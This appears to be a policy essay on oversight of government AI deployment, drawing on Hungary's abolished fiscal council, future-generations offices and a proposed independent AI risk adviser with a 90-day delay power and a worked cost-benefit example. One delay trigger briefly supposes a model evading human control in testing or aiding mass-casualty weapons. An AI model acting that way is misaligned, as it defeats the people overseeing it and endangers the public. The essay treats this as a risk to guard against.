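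That trust has since weakened. The free-market Institute of Economic Affairs complained in *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021) that the committee's scope had spread to more and more of the economy and people's way of life. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which almost every MP who voted on it in 2008 supported.

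### How Hungary's fiscal council lost its powers

Hungary's fiscal council had most of the protections that reformers recommend. Kopits (2011), its former chair, describes its short history in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*. Parliament unanimously elected its three members, who had nine-year terms, a technical staff and the right to any data they needed from public bodies within two weeks. During the drafting of the council's law, some politicians wanted it to be able to reject an unrealistic budget, but the final 2008 version gave it no such power.

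The council's staff picked about 300 of the 1,400 amendments that members of parliament had proposed to the 2010 budget. In three days they estimated the cost of each, and they found that the great majority broke a rule against measures that increase the deficit. They published the calculations, which the press covered widely.

In November 2010 the council judged the new Fidesz government's medium-term projections grossly optimistic. By the end of the year the council had lost its funding, its staff and most of its tasks. The government said it was saving money, and replaced the council's members with an unpaid part-time chair and the heads of the central bank and the state audit office. Kopits had an obvious stake in the dispute, but *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012), an economist's blog post, also describes the council as effectively abolished.

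This happened a year before the same majority merged the ombudsmen, and it weakens the idea that an office is safe as long as it cannot block anything. The council could only publish its views, yet it lasted less than two years. Fidesz evidently cared less about the council's formal powers than about who held them, since the 2012 constitution let a more compliant successor withhold consent from a budget that breaks the debt limit, which the old council could never do.

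The central bank's governor kept his job during the same period because, according to Kopits, the European Central Bank objected that attempts to remove him broke an EU treaty. Kopits says only similar EU rules could have saved the fiscal council. An adviser on AI risk has no such treaty protection.

### Impact statements for people not yet born

A different way to force an answer is to make politicians describe the long-term effects of a law before they pass it. The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose this in a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021). They trace short-term government to ignorance about the future, to a lack of concern for it, and to institutions that reward quick results. They suggest four reforms to address these causes:

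- **Research institutes inside government** would study long-term trends, choose their own subjects, and perhaps have the power to require a response from parliament.
- **Futures assemblies** would bring together 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, on a salary like a legislator's, for about two years. They would advise the government on behalf of future people.
- **Posterity impact statements** would accompany any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years.
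- **A second chamber for future generations** would have to agree to every law. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

The second chamber is the most radical of the four ideas. John and MacAskill call it speculative but think the other three could start now. The chamber would also give unelected people a veto over all legislation.

Many countries already require developers to assess a project's environmental effects and plan how to reduce the damage, and impact statements extend this practice. John and MacAskill want the statements to look ahead without a fixed end date and not to discount harms just because they come later. Lord Bird's bill in Britain's House of Lords would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead or explain why they did not need to.

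The authors distinguish a soft and a hard way of holding politicians to a statement. The soft way relies on embarrassment. The hard way would make legislators pay an insurance premium to cover the damage they expect a law to cause. No politician could personally insure a country against an AI catastrophe, but a government could charge the premium to the department that sponsors a project. A minister who wanted to deploy a risky system would then have less money for everything else.

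The weakness of impact statements is that they are usually written by the body that wants the policy. When Welsh officials assessed their own AI plan, they used the heading "Prevention" to argue for investment. An independent author would help, and so would letting a minority in parliament demand a statement, which John and MacAskill also suggest. If one third of members could demand one, for example, a government could not use its majority to avoid an assessment.

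### A model arrangement for an AI minister

In a report for International IDEA, Averchenkova and colleagues suggest giving these offices more than an advisory role but less than a veto. Governments would have to consider an office's advice at critical stages of policymaking and publicly explain any decision to reject it. The same arrangement could apply to an AI portfolio.

The minister keeps her growth targets, while a risk adviser outside her department assesses large AI deployments and the policies that encourage them. A parliamentary committee with equal numbers of governing and opposition party members chooses the adviser for a single eight-year term, and only that committee can dismiss him. The even split prevents one large party from filling the post alone, as it can under Hungary's two-thirds rule. The law also names a deputy who takes over during any vacancy.

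Parliament sets the adviser's budget for five years at a time. Developers must answer his questions within 14 days if they want to sell their systems in the country. He publishes each assessment, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The cabinet must reply within 30 days, giving its own estimate of the risk and saying which recommendations it accepts.

The adviser's finding delays approval for 90 days in three cases that parliament has listed in advance:

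1. He puts the chance that the deployment causes a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 or more.
2. The model evades human control in a test, or gives substantial help with a weapon that could kill large numbers of people.
3. The developer has not handed over the information he asked for.

Parliament can end the delay early by a simple majority, and the adviser cannot renew it for the same deployment. But the minister cannot approve anything until the cabinet replies, so ministers gain nothing by missing the deadline.

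| Part | Closest evidence | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Minister keeps growth targets | She can offer developers land or power in return for early access to models | Whether she would use this leverage for safety |
| Adviser chosen by both sides for eight years | Hungary's fiscal council had unanimous support and longer terms, and still fell | Appointment by equal numbers from each side |
| Five-year budget | Malta's guardians resigned for lack of resources | Whether a hostile majority would honour it |
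| Information within 14 days | Hungary's council had a similar right over public bodies, with mixed success | Enforcement against foreign companies |
| Published assessment | EU budget forecasts are more accurate where councils exist | Any effect on AI decisions |
| Cabinet reply within 30 days | British ministers answer the climate committee, often vaguely | Whether compulsory figures improve the replies |
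| 90-day delay | Israel's commissioner gained influence from his right to delay, but the office closed | A delay with fixed triggers and a fixed end |

The evidence is strongest for publishing an independent assessment and weakest for the delay, so a cautious government could leave the delay out at first. But without it, a minister could approve a system the day after a warning and reply a month later, when the system was already running. The fixed triggers are meant to avoid the open-ended bargaining seen in Israel.

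The appointment rules have a partial precedent in Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, a fiscal council created in 2010. The finance minister chooses its leaders, but Kopits notes that a House of Commons committee can veto their appointment or dismissal. One interviewee told Averchenkova and colleagues that the Welsh commissioner's impact took at least eight years to become measurable. If so, an adviser on a four-year term would leave before anyone could judge their work.

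The adviser would need a larger budget than the climate committee's if he ran his own tests. He could save money by using results from a public laboratory such as Britain's AI Security Institute, as long as the minister could not withhold them.

### One decision from proposal to reply

Suppose the minister wants a company's AI agents to run the computer systems behind Britain's tax offices, benefit payments and hospitals. Her department expects this to save £400 million a year for five years, or £2 billion in total. The adviser puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, which is just enough to trigger the delay.

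| Day | Who acts | What they see | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minister | Her department's case for the project | Send the plan to the adviser before cabinet decides |
| 14 | Developer | The adviser's questions | Hand over test results and incident records, and give access to the model |
| 45 | Adviser | The developer's evidence and government tests | Send the full assessment to the cabinet and to security-cleared MPs, and publish the rest |
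| 75 | Cabinet | The business case and the full assessment | Publish its reply, with its own estimate of the risk |
| 76–135 | Parliament | The published assessment and the reply | Debate both; it may end the delay |
| 135 | Minister | Everything above | Approve, change or drop the plan |

To make a decision, the cabinet needs to know how bad the catastrophe would be as well as how likely the adviser thinks it is. Suppose the adviser expects that nine out of ten such catastrophes would kill 1% of the population, or 690,000 people, and that the tenth would kill all 69 million. The average catastrophe would then kill about 7.5 million people. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, that is 750 expected deaths, or a loss of £1.5 billion if each life is valued at £2 million. More than 90% of this loss comes from the case in which everyone dies, so the cabinet should ask hard questions about that case.

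On these figures, the project is worth about £500 million if parliament lifts the delay and the minister approves at once. The adviser recommends using the 90 days to install a separate backup system that staff can run by hand. The backup would cost £200 million and the lost time another £100 million, but he thinks the backup would halve the risk. The project would then be worth about £950 million, so both the Treasury and the adviser should prefer to wait.

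The minister's officials may disagree and put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. The expected loss would then be only £150 million, and the backup would cost more than it saved. The two sides would differ only on the probability. The backup is worth having if the chance is above roughly 1 in 25,000, so a cabinet that rejects it has to explain publicly why it believes the risk is lower than that. In Britain today, the minister's office could keep that judgement private.

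The cabinet could still reject the advice. If it does, and parliament does not object, the minister can approve the project on day 135 without the backup. The public would know who made that choice and why.

### Where it could still fail

The adviser's estimate might be wrong. If he is too cautious, the country loses useful technology, and if he is too relaxed, his approval gives ministers an excuse. He should publish a range and say what evidence would change his mind, although a wide range would let the cabinet pick whichever end it likes.

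The probability trigger also invites argument about small differences. Officials who want to avoid the delay would press for an estimate just below the threshold, such as 1 in 11,000, much as governments under strict budget rules seem to have made their forecasts more favourable. Leaving the estimate to the adviser reduces this problem. A failed test is harder to dispute than a probability, so parliament might rely more on that trigger.

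A minister could also divide a large project into smaller ones. A hundred deployments, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, would not trigger the delay on probability alone, but their combined risk would be about 1 in 200. The adviser would need to publish a running total of the risk as well as an assessment of each project.

Many decisions would never reach the minister. A company can release a model on the internet without asking him, and a developer abroad may prefer to leave a small market rather than hand over its test results. The timetable is also slow. A developer might update the model several times in 135 days, so the minister could approve a system the adviser had not examined. The law would have to require a new assessment after any major change, which would add to the delays that companies complain about.

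Finally, a determined majority could repeal the whole arrangement, as Hungary's did. Publication makes this embarrassing but does not prevent it.

### The objection that nobody elected the adviser

Voters can remove an elected minister if they think she took too many risks or too few, but the adviser is not accountable to anyone in this way. He claims to protect future people, who cannot tell him that he has misunderstood them, so he could pass off his own opinions as their interests. Too much caution could also harm future people by denying them medicines or wealth that AI would have brought.

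The simplest reply is that the adviser does not make the decision. Parliament creates the post, lists the triggers and can end any delay, and the cabinet can reject his advice. This answers most of the objection to his published assessments but less of the objection to the delay. A ninety-day delay can end a project if investors leave, which makes it a small veto in practice. Parliament's right to lift the delay is therefore essential to the design.

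The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations* (2015) offers a broader reply, drawing on the political theorist Pierre Rosanvallon. He argues that democracy has always included oversight as well as elections. Ancient Athens, for example, had public auditors, some of them chosen by lot. The philosopher Philip Pettit adds that some watchdogs need to be unelected, because elected politicians have motives of their own. On this view, an adviser on AI risk is no less democratic than an auditor. But an auditor checks accounts against known rules, and there are no agreed rules for how much catastrophic risk a country should accept.

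The foundation therefore wants citizens to take part in an office's work. It cites Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses medical treatments and used a council of citizens to advise on the values behind its decisions. An AI adviser could supply the probabilities and ask a similar panel, or one of John and MacAskill's assemblies, how much growth people would give up for a lower risk. No panel could speak for all unborn people, because its members would be people living now and unborn people will disagree among themselves.

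The objection that the adviser's clients cannot speak for themselves is weaker for AI, because many of the people at risk are already voters. They can tell the adviser he is too cautious and elect a parliament that changes his powers. He needs to speak for the unborn only when a decision would mainly affect them, and in those cases he should state his assumptions and claim less authority.

### A committee, a regulator or a security council

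A government could instead give the task to a parliamentary committee, which would avoid the democratic objection because voters elect its members. The committee could question the minister in public, as Finland's Committee for the Future might if it were bolder. But the foundation doubts that the Finnish model would work as well where party divisions are sharper. Members from the governing party may not want to embarrass their own minister, and few members have the expertise to challenge a developer's test results. An outside adviser could help with both problems. *Constitutional role of independent fiscal institutions in the Eurozone* argues that fiscal councils can strengthen parliaments in budget decisions if they provide reliable information independently of the government, and if the government must either comply with their advice or explain why it has not.

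An independent regulator, unlike the adviser, could refuse permission. It is the better choice for individual AI products once parliament has agreed on a safety standard, because a company then has to meet the standard instead of waiting 90 days. Without a standard, the regulator would make the political judgement itself, and the democratic objection would be stronger. A regulator that licenses products also has little say over a cabinet's growth targets or its plans to attract data centres. It would be more likely to be captured by industry than an adviser with a small staff and no licences to grant.

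A national security council can act fastest. It can discuss secrets that an adviser would have to leave out of a published assessment, such as a newly discovered weakness in the cryptography that protects banks. But the public would not learn whether its members had considered a warning or dismissed it, and most of them would belong to the cabinet that set the growth target. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) calls a body that mainly aligns its members' work a "coordinator" and warns that it tends to amplify the interests its members share. The ministers on a security council share an interest in economic growth.

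Stix also points out that institutions are hard to change, so a country that starts with a secret council may struggle to open it up later. The adviser's assessment could go to all three bodies. The security council would read the secret parts, the committee would question the minister about her reply, and the regulator would use the findings to write its safety standard. If a government can set up only one new body, the choice depends mainly on its laws. Where parliament has already decided which AI systems are too dangerous to allow, the government needs a regulator to enforce that decision. Most parliaments have not decided this, and an adviser whom the cabinet must answer would at least make them discuss it.
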